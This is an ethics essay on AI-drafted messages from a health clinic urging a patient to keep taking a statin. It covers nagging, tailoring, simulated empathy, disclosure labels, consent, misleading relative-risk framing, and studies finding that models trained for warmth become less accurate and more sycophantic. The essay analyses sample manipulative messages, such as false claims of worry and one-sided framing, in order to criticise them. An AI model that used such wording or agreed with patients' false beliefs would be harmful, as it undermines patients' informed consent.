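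A nurse could have written any of these messages by hand. The most obvious thing an AI system adds is scale, which mostly raises the stakes. If message C wrongs one patient, sending it to 100,000 people wrongs many more, but that doesn't make an acceptable message unacceptable. Scale also changes what the sender can foresee. A nurse who writes one warm note may have no idea that the reader is prone to guilt, but a clinic that writes to 100,000 people can be sure that some of them are. Saghai notes that an influence that is mild for most people may be much stronger for those who are psychologically vulnerable, and that health promoters are responsible for effects they could reasonably predict.

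Tailoring a message to a patient can make it more or less acceptable. Message B is better than A because it responds to this patient's problem. But a system with access to the record could also learn that the patient lives alone and answers most quickly when a message sounds lonely. Using that knowledge would be manipulation on almost any account. In an early analysis from 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation partly as playing on a supposed weakness.

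Tailoring also undermines the usual way of judging whether an influence is easy to resist. Faden and Beauchamp, and Saghai after them, ask how an average person would react. This works for a poster or a standard letter, but much less well for a message tailored to one patient, who may be unable to resist a sentence that an average reader could ignore. So far, the evidence for this danger is mixed. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) cites research in which personalised messages from ChatGPT persuaded people better than general ones. But the vaccine chatbots in the Pennsylvania trial had access to each parent's main objection and still did no better than a web page.

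Tireless patience can be a benefit, since a patient can ask the same question six times at three in the morning without annoying anyone. It becomes a problem when the sender uses it to keep asking the patient to comply. Nagging is one of Noggle's standard examples of manipulation. A nurse can only do so much of it because it takes time and is embarrassing, but software doesn't have these limits. Suppose a patient has decided against a statin, and each new message has a 5% chance of wearing them down. Any single message is easy to resist, but after 20 messages, if the chances are independent, the probability that the patient has given in is about 64%. Such persistence changes the moral judgment because it turns a series of harmless requests into pressure. A simple automatic reminder can do this too, but a language model can make each request sound fresh and considerate, so the patient may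 take longer to see it as nagging.

Expressing care also takes an AI system almost no effort. When a busy nurse phones to ask about your legs, the call is evidence that somebody thought you were worth the time, but the same words from a language model aren't, because it produces them for everyone. These expressions can be automatic. Dönmez and Falenska asked three older models to write one reply to each of thousands of posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the person, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Among human replies that had changed someone's mind, trust was the second least common of the nine social signals the researchers measured.

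Crowdworkers judged the AI replies more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of comparisons. However, they were guessing how someone else would react, and no poster changed their view in response to a model. It is also unclear whether phrases of trust much influenced the crowdworkers' preference, since the successful human replies seldom used them. The study is better evidence that models tend to use this language than that the language persuades people.

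Warmth that takes no effort to produce changes the ethical assessment of a message only when the message relies on that warmth as evidence of concern. Message C does, because "I've been worried about you" gives the patient a reason to respond only if someone has been worried. The assessment of Message B barely changes, since the patient can check what it describes and offers.

The last difference is that no professional is answerable in the conversation. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (Kiener, 2021) shows why this might matter. Kiener finds that transparency, rationality and easy resistibility need complicated adjustments before they work as conditions of voluntary consent, and proposes instead that a nudge undermines consent if and only if it can't be "interpersonally justified" to the patient. A patient can ask a nurse, "Why did you put it like that?" and the nurse can explain,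 apologise or be caught out. A chatbot would also answer, but its answer might have nothing to do with why the clinic set it up to phrase things that way.

Whether this changes the verdict depends on who at the clinic can explain the chatbot's messages. If the clinic names someone who knows why they are worded as they are, the patient loses some convenience but can still get a justification. For message D, nobody at the clinic could offer one except that the wording produced refills, which is no reason for the patient to take a statin. In *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?*, Vilaza and McCashin (2021) warn that people can become attached to a therapy chatbot, which makes them easier to manipulate, for instance into buying products. They add that manipulation is less regulated in digital mental health care than in ordinary psychotherapy.

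AI could also give patients more control over how others influence them. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) propose letting patients choose how their AI doctor talks to them. They had GPT-4 write conversations about a breast cancer case in four styles. The paternalistic doctor recommends a treatment and presses for it, while the informative doctor only sets out the facts. The interpretive doctor helps the patient work out what they value, and the deliberative doctor also argues for some values over others. GPT-4 imitated all four styles recognisably, but it also wrote the patient's lines, so the exercise doesn't show how real patients would respond.

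The idea would suit the statin patient well. Someone who has asked their clinic to argue with them has much less reason to complain about a persuasive message than someone who never agreed to one. It would also be easy for a clinic to offer, since a model can change style on request in a way most doctors can't. But the choice has to cover the system's goal as well as its tone. Otherwise, a patient who picks the interpretive style could get a gentle conversation that always ends in a refill.

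## Whether simulated empathy deceives patients

Message C opens with "I've been worried about you", although nobody at the clinic has been worrying about this patient. Some critics think that all machine-written sympathy is deceptive in much the same way. Applied to the statin patient, their argument has four steps:

- Warm words imply that someone cares about the patient.
- Nobody does.
- The patient comes to believe that somebody cares, or acts as if they believed it.
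- The patient relies on that belief when deciding about the statin.

If every step is true, the clinic has obtained a medical decision partly through a falsehood. If only the last step is false, the clinic has still misled the patient, but the deception did not change the treatment.

The argument's strength also depends on how the clinic sends the message. It could send C without mentioning that software wrote it. It could add a line such as "This message comes from our automated assistant." Or the patient's doctor, Dr Lee, could approve an AI draft and send it under her name.

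### What warm words tell the patient

The sentence "this must be frightening" is about the patient, and it is accurate if the patient is frightened, whoever or whatever wrote it. In "I've been worried about you", the speaker reports a feeling of their own. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* makes the same distinction. It predicts that AI will do well at recognising emotions, but calls a reply that seems to share an emotional experience "untruthful" because the AI has no experience to share.

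Readers seem to make this distinction too. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, people wrote about their own emotional experiences, and the AI label lowered ratings mainly for replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* adds that replies focused on understanding scored almost the same under either label.

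"This must be frightening" can still mislead if it suggests that a person has noticed the patient's fear. Some participants chose to wait just so a human would read what they had written, even if no reply came. Message B mostly avoids this problem because its first sentence explains that the clinic knows about the aching because the patient told a nurse.

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that people who say AI can't be empathic because it can't feel are applying a stricter standard than health care normally uses. The usual clinical standard is to understand a patient and show that understanding, so B doesn't need a feeling behind it to count as empathic. C doesn't meet this standard because it misunderstands why the patient stopped, and it also claims a feeling.

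### Whether it is true that nobody cares

The software presumably doesn't care about patients, but a manager at the clinic may. The manager may have set up message B because patients were stopping their statins without telling anyone, and may care about those patients as a group. That concern could make "Your heart matters to us", from message C, true, but not "I've been worried about you", which describes one person's concern for one patient.

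Defenders of AI sympathy often compare it with tired or scripted human kindness. A nurse near the end of a twelve-hour shift may tell a patient "I'm so sorry to hear that" and feel nothing, and a call-centre worker may read the same words from a screen. Few people would call either of them a liar, since such phrases are partly conventional, like "Dear" in a letter to a stranger.

The comparison shows that a missing feeling isn't enough to make a sentence deceptive. But if the nurse had never heard of the patient and said "I've been worried about you", she would be lying, however tired she was. So the comparison excuses an AI's conventional phrases but not the opening of message C. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* draws a different lesson. It calls AI's apparent lead in empathy "a symptom, not the disease" and says health systems should stop exhausting their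 doctors.

The claim that nobody cares may be false in Dr Lee's case. If she read about the patient's aching, felt sorry, and used software to word her message, the sympathy it expresses is her own.

### Whether patients believe it and rely on it

Patients who aren't told who wrote a message probably assume that a person did. In a survey at Duke University, described below, people were about equally satisfied with a reply whether the researchers said the doctor had written it or said nothing about its author. A clinic that doesn't disclose its use of AI therefore benefits from this assumption without having to claim that a person wrote the message.

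Labelling a message as AI-generated should keep most patients from believing that a person is behind it, but they may still respond to its warmth. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that simulated empathy sets off reactions in the "social brain" that shouldn't occur, because there is nobody at the other end. Even if they are right, patients can react this way without holding a false belief, just as films can make people cry without deceiving them. If a labelled message makes a patient feel obliged to a program, that is closer to manipulation than to deception.

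*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that an AI had caring motives, others that its motives were manipulative, and a third group that it had no motives. The first group found the AI more empathetic than the others did. Tagesson and Stenseke take this as a sign that attitudes to AI can change. It also suggests that a clinic could make its assistant seem more empathetic just by telling patients that it cares about them.

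The best evidence that patients rely on such beliefs comes from research on doctors. Montemayor and colleagues report that trust in the physician is the biggest predictor of adherence, and that a major predictor of that trust is whether the patient thinks the physician is genuinely worried when they discuss something worrying. If so, an AI message that says "I've been worried about you" is well suited to getting patients to refill their prescriptions, and it works by giving them the false impression that the AI was worried. However, these findings are about doctors responding in real time, and the chatbot trials gave little sign that empathic wording changes behaviour.

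The table applies the argument to message C.

| Step | AI not disclosed | AI disclosed | Sent under Dr Lee's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words imply that someone cares | Yes | Less clearly | Yes, that Dr Lee does |
| Nobody does | True of the worry | True of the worry | Depends on Dr Lee |
| The patient believes it or acts as if they did | Likely | Belief unlikely, some reaction possible | Likely |
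| The patient relies on it | Possible | Less likely | Most likely, if they trust her |

The argument is strongest when patients aren't told that an AI wrote the message, and weakest when they are. Sending the message under Dr Lee's name could be entirely honest or the worst of the three cases, depending on what she did before sending it.

### Critics who object even when the patient knows

Three groups of critics think empathic AI is wrong, or at least worth much less than human empathy, even when everyone knows it is AI.

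Montemayor and colleagues conclude that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They define clinical empathy as imagining what a situation feels like to a particular patient, guided by an emotional response to that patient. They allow that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, but compare a system with only this kind of empathy to psychopaths, who can recognize other people's feelings but lack remorse. They also argue that any help a machine gives is accidental because it has no intention to help.

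The comparison with psychopaths is a fair warning about message D, which could detect what moves a patient and use it to get refills. The claim about accidents is weaker. A smoke alarm doesn't intend to help either, but it's no accident that it wakes people, because somebody designed and tested it to do that. A clinic could likewise check whether its messages respond to patients' real complaints.

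In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) asks why people like AI's empathic replies until they learn that AI wrote them. Tagesson and Stenseke quote two explanations from Perry. One is that once people know AI produced the words, they can't feel that anyone shares their pain or joy. The other is that human empathy takes effort and so shows that you matter to someone, while AI's has "no emotional or time cost".

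Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doesn't recognise it. They also suggest that a personalised system could treat one person as more important than any other, as a friend does. That might work for a companion app, but a clinic that writes to 100,000 patients can't honestly tell each of them that they matter most.

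#### The recognition argument

Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, a Hastings Center Report article, argues that AI lacks not only empathy but also something more basic that patients need, which is *recognition*, an idea from the philosopher Hegel. To recognise someone is to treat them as a subject, a person whose reasons count, rather than as an object to manage. In Kreitmair's example, a woman with possible heart disease wants to postpone a test because she is about to fly out to help her son with a new baby. Her cardiologist advises against waiting, but takes her reasons seriously in giving that advice.

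Kreitmair contrasts the cardiologist with "Linda", a voice agent from the company Hippocratic AI that phones patients who have been in hospital with heart failure. In the company's demonstration, Linda tells a patient played by an actor that it is his "AI chronic care manager". It then says, "I'm relieved you're back home," and asks about his grandchildren and the breed of his dog. On-screen captions read "Builds rapport with patient" and "Expresses empathy". Once he has answered, Linda moves on to his medications. Linda therefore discloses that it is an AI but still falsely reports a feeling, as message C does in its opening.

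According to Kreitmair, recognition has at least three necessary conditions, and chatbots meet none of them:

- **Voluntariness.** Recognition counts only if the other party could have withheld it. If you dangle someone off a skyscraper until they call you an equal, they haven't recognised you, and Linda has even less choice about being polite.
- **Capacity for consciousness.** Recognising someone means imagining their point of view, and a being that has never consciously imagined anything can't do that.
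- **Mutuality.** Each side must have a moral claim on the other. Insulting a nurse wrongs the nurse, but in Kreitmair's view nobody can wrong Linda.

Kreitmair then argues that patients are justified in expecting recognition from a clinical encounter. Shared decision-making makes no sense without it, and the old paternalism was wrong because it treated patients as objects. Developers seem to know that patients expect recognition, since they give chatbots names, faces and small talk. Offering patients an imitation is therefore like showing a photograph of a sunny lake to a plant you know needs sun and water. Kreitmair adds that an imitation of recognition isn't enough for a good encounter, even if it improves adherence.

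The condition about consciousness is the most disputable, since philosophers disagree about whether imagining can be unconscious. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because failing any of the other conditions would be enough. The point about developers is weak, since a company might add small talk simply because customers like it. The appeal to shared decision-making is much better, because a patient and a program can't share a decision if only one of them has anything at stake.

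Kreitmair answers two objections. The first is that some patients prefer chatbots, partly because they feel less judged. Kreitmair replies that acceptance means something only when it comes from someone who could have disapproved, so a chatbot can't accept anyone. This seems right about psychotherapy, but a patient who wants to admit to skipping tablets may not be looking for acceptance.

The second objection is that there aren't enough clinicians. Kreitmair replies that staff shortages don't force health systems to provide inadequate encounters, and that other solutions may exist. A patient who can't reach anyone tonight will find this reply unsatisfying. It works better as a warning to managers, who might otherwise treat a cheap chatbot as a reason not to hire nurses.

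Kreitmair accepts medical chatbots where patients have no justified expectation of recognition, as when they book an appointment or look up a medical fact. Even then, Kreitmair argues, developers should remove the imitation of a person, including the avatar, the personality and the remarks about the dog, and chatbots should only supplement human clinicians. Kreitmair leaves open whether empathic AI is acceptable for patients who lack the capacity to make decisions, such as some people with dementia. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, also hold that the answer varies by use, arguing that each of the three medical uses they compare needs a different set of empathic abilities.

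Message A is fine by Kreitmair's rule. Message B is harder to judge, because it deals with a real decision but leaves it to a conversation with the doctor. Kreitmair would probably remove "That sounds wearing, and it makes sense to want it to stop" and keep the facts and the offer. That seems too strict. The sentence doesn't replace recognition by the doctor, and a patient who feels awkward about having stopped might need it before accepting the offer. The argument is more convincing against a system like Linda, which holds the whole conversation itself.

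### In defence of machine empathy

In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues consider what AI's expressions of empathy do for the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI can really empathise. These expressions can leave people feeling that someone understands and cares about them. People get tired of empathising and favour members of their own group, but ChatGPT showed neither tendency in the team's informal tests. A patient whom staff find difficult might therefore get a kinder answer from software than from a person.

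They also point out that people often tell a virtual agent things they would hide from a person, because they worry less about being judged. One member of the public in *Cautious optimism*, a study of views on medical AI, said, "I do not want to disclose certain things to a human doctor". Many patients stop taking a statin without telling their provider, so a chatbot that found out why could do some good. But the clinic would have to tell patients who reads their answers. If a patient confesses to the chatbot because "it's only a computer", and Dr Lee sees the transcript the next morning, the clinic has deceived the patient in a different way.

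These defenders agree with the critics in opposing undisclosed AI, so they too would reject an undisclosed message C. Inzlicht and colleagues write that "deploying empathic AI without transparency is dishonest and manipulative", and that technologies shouldn't depend on people's naivety to work. They also warn that empathic AI could lead people to put its creators' interests ahead of their own.

The best argument in defence of simulated empathy is that patients really do benefit from feeling understood, whatever causes the feeling. A message may, for example, really calm a frightened patient. Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares this benefit with the placebo effect and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using empathic AI. A doctor who gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it a painkiller may relieve the pain but still wrong the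 patient by deceiving them.

The comparison with a sugar pill is useful, but it counts mainly against hiding the use of AI. Giving the pill is wrong because the doctor lies about it. If patients still find a message comforting when they know software wrote it, the clinic can comfort them without lying. Experiments on labeling messages as AI-written test how much of the comfort remains.

### What a label does to comfort

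Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the real source of a message from its presumed source. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they realised a message came from AI.

The most relevant evidence for clinics comes from *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,455 members of the Duke health system's patient panel in late 2023. Participants read made-up exchanges about a refill, a side effect or a possible cancer, with replies written by either doctors or GPT-3.5. Regardless of who wrote the reply, the researchers attributed it to the doctor, attributed it to a computer, or named no author.

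Participants preferred the AI's text by 0.30 points out of 5 for satisfaction and by 0.43 for feeling cared for. Saying that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming the doctor, and by 0.09 compared with saying nothing. The share of participants who were satisfied was 78% when told that a computer had written the reply, 82% when told that the doctor had, and 81% when told nothing. These effects did not differ significantly with the seriousness of the topic. The participants were only imagining themselves as the patient, and most were well educated, so disclosing AI authorship could lower satisfaction more for someone waiting for their own scan result.

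*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reports a study with a similar design and 1,454 participants recruited online. Each participant read one of 65 patient questions from Reddit and a reply written by either a physician or ChatGPT. The researchers told them, truly or falsely, which had written the reply. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

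| Real author | Stated author | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | ChatGPT | 2.33 | 2.76 |

The text mattered about three times as much as the stated author. A correctly labelled ChatGPT reply scored 0.72 points higher for empathy than a correctly labelled physician's reply, though the physicians were volunteers on a public forum. The researchers excluded anyone who misremembered the stated author, and the groups who thought they were reading a chatbot ended up about half the size of the others. If this excluded many people, the estimated drop in empathy ratings from the chatbot label could be somewhat off.

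Onlookers may mind even less. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people, who rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew which replies came from AI. Some of the human replies came from trained crisis responders.

These results suggest that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it somewhat less comforting, but most of the comfort remains. People still care who wrote the message, though. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's at once. In *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent studies, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) likewise find that people sometimes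 rate AI's empathy higher but still prefer to get empathy from humans. Perry and Inzlicht, who took opposite sides in the earlier debate, both co-wrote the review. A clinic that hides its use of AI is therefore withholding something many patients would want to know, even if they like the message.

### What a label does to influence

Labels may have less effect on persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about public policies, which moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Readers saw a label naming an AI author, a label naming a human author, or no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much readers changed their views or how accurate they thought the message was. The study could have missed a small effect, but probably not one that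 removed most of the shift.

Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which people disliked AI-written vaccine messages when they were labeled as AI-written rather than attributed to an authority such as the CDC. In another study, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. In a third, people thought the source was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. In a study of 4,976 participants, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that people thought headlines were less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by humans.

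The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different things. A person can rate an argument as unpersuasive because a machine wrote it and still change their mind after reading it. The kind of message may also matter, since readers can weigh a policy argument for themselves but mostly have to take a headline on trust. If so, a label would weaken message C more than B, because C depends on the patient believing that someone is worried.

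However, none of these experiments used a sympathetic message that asked a patient to take a medicine. A label could quite possibly make message C less comforting without making the patient less likely to order the refill. The label would then reduce the benefit of the warmth to the patient but not to the clinic.

That result would weaken the deception argument in one respect. If patients who know about the AI order as many refills as those who don't, a false belief about who wrote the message can't be causing the refills. But it would also mean that a label doesn't protect patients from influence. Even with a label, message C leaves out the muscle pain and is written to get a refill, and the clinic couldn't defend it by saying patients knew software wrote it.

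A clinic's main excuse for hiding its use of AI is the fear that disclosure will lead patients to stop taking useful drugs. If disclosure doesn't reduce refills, that fear is groundless. If it does, some of the refills may have depended on a false belief, which is a reason to disclose.

However, a label might also reduce refills because patients wrongly distrust accurate information from an AI, as Altay and Gilardi's participants distrusted true headlines. A clinic could test this by sending messages B and C both with and without a label. If the label reduced the response to C much more than to B, C's effect probably depended on patients believing that somebody was worried. If the response to both fell equally, general distrust of AI would be the more likely cause, and the clinic could respond by naming a clinician who had checked the facts.

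### Sympathy under a doctor's name

In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, text written by ChatGPT but attributed to a physician scored highest for both empathy and trust. A clinic that wants patients to find its messages empathetic and trustworthy therefore has a reason to send AI drafts under doctors' names.

AI-generated empathy can persuade people without deceiving them. *Balancing Empathy and Accountability* (Selinger, 2024) describes an emergency doctor treating a 96-year-old woman whose lungs had filled with fluid. Her three children kept demanding an intravenous drip that could have killed her, and the doctor's explanations hadn't persuaded them. They stopped objecting after he used an explanation from ChatGPT that began, "I truly understand how much you care for your mother". The doctor knew the family's fears and was trying to save their mother, so the words described his situation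 fairly well even though he hadn't written them. People also use someone else's words to express their own concern when they choose a condolence card.

*Why care resists coding* distinguishes AI that supports a clinician who remains answerable for the communication from AI that replaces part of the work of relating to patients. A draft under Dr Lee's name could do either. Suppose she spends ten seconds approving each of 60 drafts. One of them tells the statin patient, "I was so sorry to hear about your legs." When the patient comes in a week later, Dr Lee asks cheerfully how the tablets are going, apparently unaware of the message.

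The patient now knows that the sympathy was empty, and the harm goes beyond losing some kind words. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people use empathy to predict how close and committed someone will be in future, and that it predicts this less well when people automate or outsource it. The patient had taken the message to mean that Dr Lee knew about the aching and would consider it when she next prescribed something. This false belief could affect their treatment, because they might not mention the pain again.

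The damage may spread to doctors who write their own messages. Rubin and colleagues found that when participants suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, they felt less empathy and support from it. If patients come to assume that AI drafts every sympathetic message, they will give less credit even to a doctor who wrote hers carefully herself.

Selinger suggests that doctors dictate their own replies and let AI make the wording warmer. Before sending each message, software could then lock it for a minimum time or occasionally require the doctor to answer a question about its contents. These checks would make it harder to approve drafts unread, but they would take time.

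Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, which 33% ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording would be accurate under Selinger's scheme, where the doctor supplies the content, but misleading for the AI replies in the Duke survey, which GPT-3.5 wrote and doctors barely changed. For a draft like that, Dr Lee could say, "An automated tool drafted this message, and I read and approved it," as long as she had read it.

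## Informed consent to treatment and to being influenced

A patient can know that software drafted Dr Lee's message without agreeing to the message's purpose. Consent to *treatment* here means agreeing to take a statin every day for years, while consent to *being influenced* means agreeing to receive messages from a system built to change the patient's behaviour. A patient can give one kind of consent without the other. Some people want the statin but dislike being coaxed, and others enjoy a friendly chatbot without learning how much the drug would help them.

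### Consent to the treatment

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when a person who is able to decide gives it voluntarily and with enough information. The law doesn't require consent forms for most medical care, and clinics rarely use them for refills. But a misleading message can still lead a patient to restart a drug. The usual conditions of valid consent (competence, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness) help distinguish warm messages that do good from those that do harm.

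Hawkins and Charland (2020), in *Decision-Making Capacity*, note that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults are competent to make their own medical decisions. Competence is specific to each decision, so someone may be able to choose between morning and evening tablets but not to weigh a small risk ten years away. A written message can help such a person because they can reread it, choose the time of day when they think best, and have a relative with them. But the sender can't see who is reading, so if message C gets the reply "YES", the clinic knows only that someone holding the phone typed it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, concludes that AI cannot establish competence, voluntariness or final authorisation.

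The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three standards courts have used to decide which facts a patient needs: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. A language model could meet the last standard better than a leaflet, because it can ask what matters to the patient and address it. But it could also use the patient's answers to leave out the facts most likely to deter them.

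Vague wording can also mislead. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people on statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its frequency at 34% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated 8%. So the statement in message B that "some people" get muscle pain may frighten the patient more than a figure would.

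Understanding is a separate condition. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the patient hasn't understood everything the doctor ought to disclose. Still, a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood an important risk should try to explain it again. Chatbots are well suited to this, and they make misunderstandings much easier to discover. If a patient tells the clinic's chatbot that they no longer need their statin because their cholesterol is now fine, the clinic has a written record of the mistake and can hardly claim it didn't know.

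Consent can be involuntary even when no one makes a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a doctor who invites her own patient into a study she runs. He fears that his care would suffer if he declined, though she has suggested nothing of the kind. Many people think his consent is still involuntary because she has so much more power than he does. The statin patient could have a similar fear after reading that the clinic has been "worried". Adding "Your care here won't change, whatever you decide" would help. But a system that keeps whichever wording produces the most refills, like the one behind message D, might well drop that sentence.

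### How "a quarter less risk" can mislead

Suppose the drug has the effects below over ten years in a group of people like the statin patient. The numbers are invented, and the benefit and harm are deliberately the same size.

| | Without the statin | With the statin | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke | 8 in 100 | 6 in 100 | 2 fewer in 100 | A quarter less |
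| Muscle pain | 8 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 2 more in 100 | A quarter more |

The clinic could now send this: "It's hard to keep taking a tablet when you feel well, and wanting to stop makes sense. The good news is that your statin cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter. Only about 2 extra people in 100 get muscle pain from it. You deserve that protection. Shall we order your refill?"

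The figures in the message are all correct, but it gives the benefit as a relative change, which sounds large, and the harm as an absolute change, which sounds small. Someone who wanted to discourage patients could write, just as accurately, that the statin "raises the risk of muscle pain by a quarter and spares only 2 people in 100 a heart attack or stroke".

The choice of frame can reverse a decision. Suppose the patient would accept some aching if the statin prevented at least 5 heart attacks or strokes per 100 people. They guess that their starting risk is 30 in 100. Reducing that by a quarter would prevent 7.5, so they order the refill. With the true figure of 2, they would have declined.

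Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested this kind of guessing on readers of a BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers saw that the risk fell from 19 to 9 in 100, and others saw only that it fell by 50%. When the second group guessed the underlying risks, their median answers were 17 and 9, close to the true figures. But individual readers were typically wrong by 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower one, while readers who saw the absolute figures typically remembered them exactly. A patient deciding alone relies on their own guess, so the accuracy of the group's median doesn't help them. Four-fifths of these readers had a degree, so many patients would probably do worse.

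Farmer and colleagues also cite a study of hypothetical choices in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when its benefit was described in relative terms, but only 15% when it was described in absolute terms. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a Cochrane review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, found that relative reductions probably persuade people more, but none of the comparisons it covered measured behaviour. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians to use absolute risks. Its *Rationale and impact* records that the committee considered relative risks misleading when presented alone.

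Warmth probably makes the framing more effective, though these studies didn't test the combination. The clinic's message expresses sympathy, states the benefit, mentions muscle pain in one flat sentence, and then offers approval ("You deserve that protection") just before the request. In a similar technique, a doctor begins and ends a bad prognosis with hopeful news. Bioethicists disagree about how much such mild manipulation undermines consent. It is easier to defend when it comforts someone who has no decision to make than when it precedes a request.

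A version that would pass keeps the sympathy and changes the figures:

"You told our nurse that your muscles have ached since you started the statin. That sounds wearing. Without the statin, about 8 in 100 people with your level of risk have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and 92 don't. With it, about 6 do and 94 don't. About 10 in 100 people get muscle pain with the statin, compared with 8 in 100 without it. Because you've already had aching, your chance may be higher. You could try a lower dose or a different medicine, or stay off statins. Would you like to talk it over with Dr Lee? Your care here won't change, whatever you decide."

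This message presents benefit and harm in the same format and gives the numbers of people who do and don't stay well. It also includes the caveat that the group's figure for muscle pain may not apply to this patient.

No format is perfectly neutral. In three of the four scenarios in an experiment reported in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people thought side effects were more likely when they read frequencies ("10 in 100") than when they read percentages. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* found no difference between positive and negative framing, but that trial had only 91 participants. Honest figures don't necessarily reduce uptake. *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes a study in which patients with osteoporosis accepted treatment more often after seeing how much it would lower their own absolute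 risk. A benefit of 2 in 100 may not have that effect, but it is reasonable for some patients to decline treatment because the benefit is small.

### When warmth makes a model less accurate

A doctor can check a fixed message before it goes out, but a chatbot has to answer correctly during the conversation. Training it to be warmer may make its answers less accurate.

The main evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published in *Nature* in 2026 after releasing a first version in 2025. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five language models on the rewrites and asked the original and warm models questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

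| Type of question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All questions, with nothing personal added | 7.4 |
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| User says they are sad | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, so these are large increases. (The article's summary mentions 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the averages.) The warm models also agreed with users' false beliefs more often, which researchers call *sycophancy*. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models respond that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might entertain the idea.

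Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had weaker and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that explanation. They say a model trained to be warm should be compared with one trained on the same kind of conversations without the wording changed. When they made that comparison on three models, neutral training lowered scores on medical exam questions by 2, 3 and 10 points, and warm training lowered them by 3, 4 and 9. On this evidence, the extra training lowered the scores and the warm tone made little difference.

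Their other results are less favorable to warmth. When they trained the models on material closer to the test tasks, uniformly warm replies lowered honesty test scores by 23, 9 and 13 points, while replies whose tone suited the task changed them by −8, +20 and −6. Instructing one small model to be warm about everything lowered its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%, though its arithmetic improved. With another model, an instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided most of the loss.

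The two teams may both be partly right. Two of Shi and colleagues' three models were small, and small models may lose accuracy from almost any retraining, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger ones. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models agreeable personas and found that this increased sycophancy far more in some than in others. Clinics can now buy much newer models than any of these, so they can't rely on the exact figures, but they can run the same kind of test on their own chatbot, using messages from sad patients with mistaken beliefs as well as neutral exam questions.

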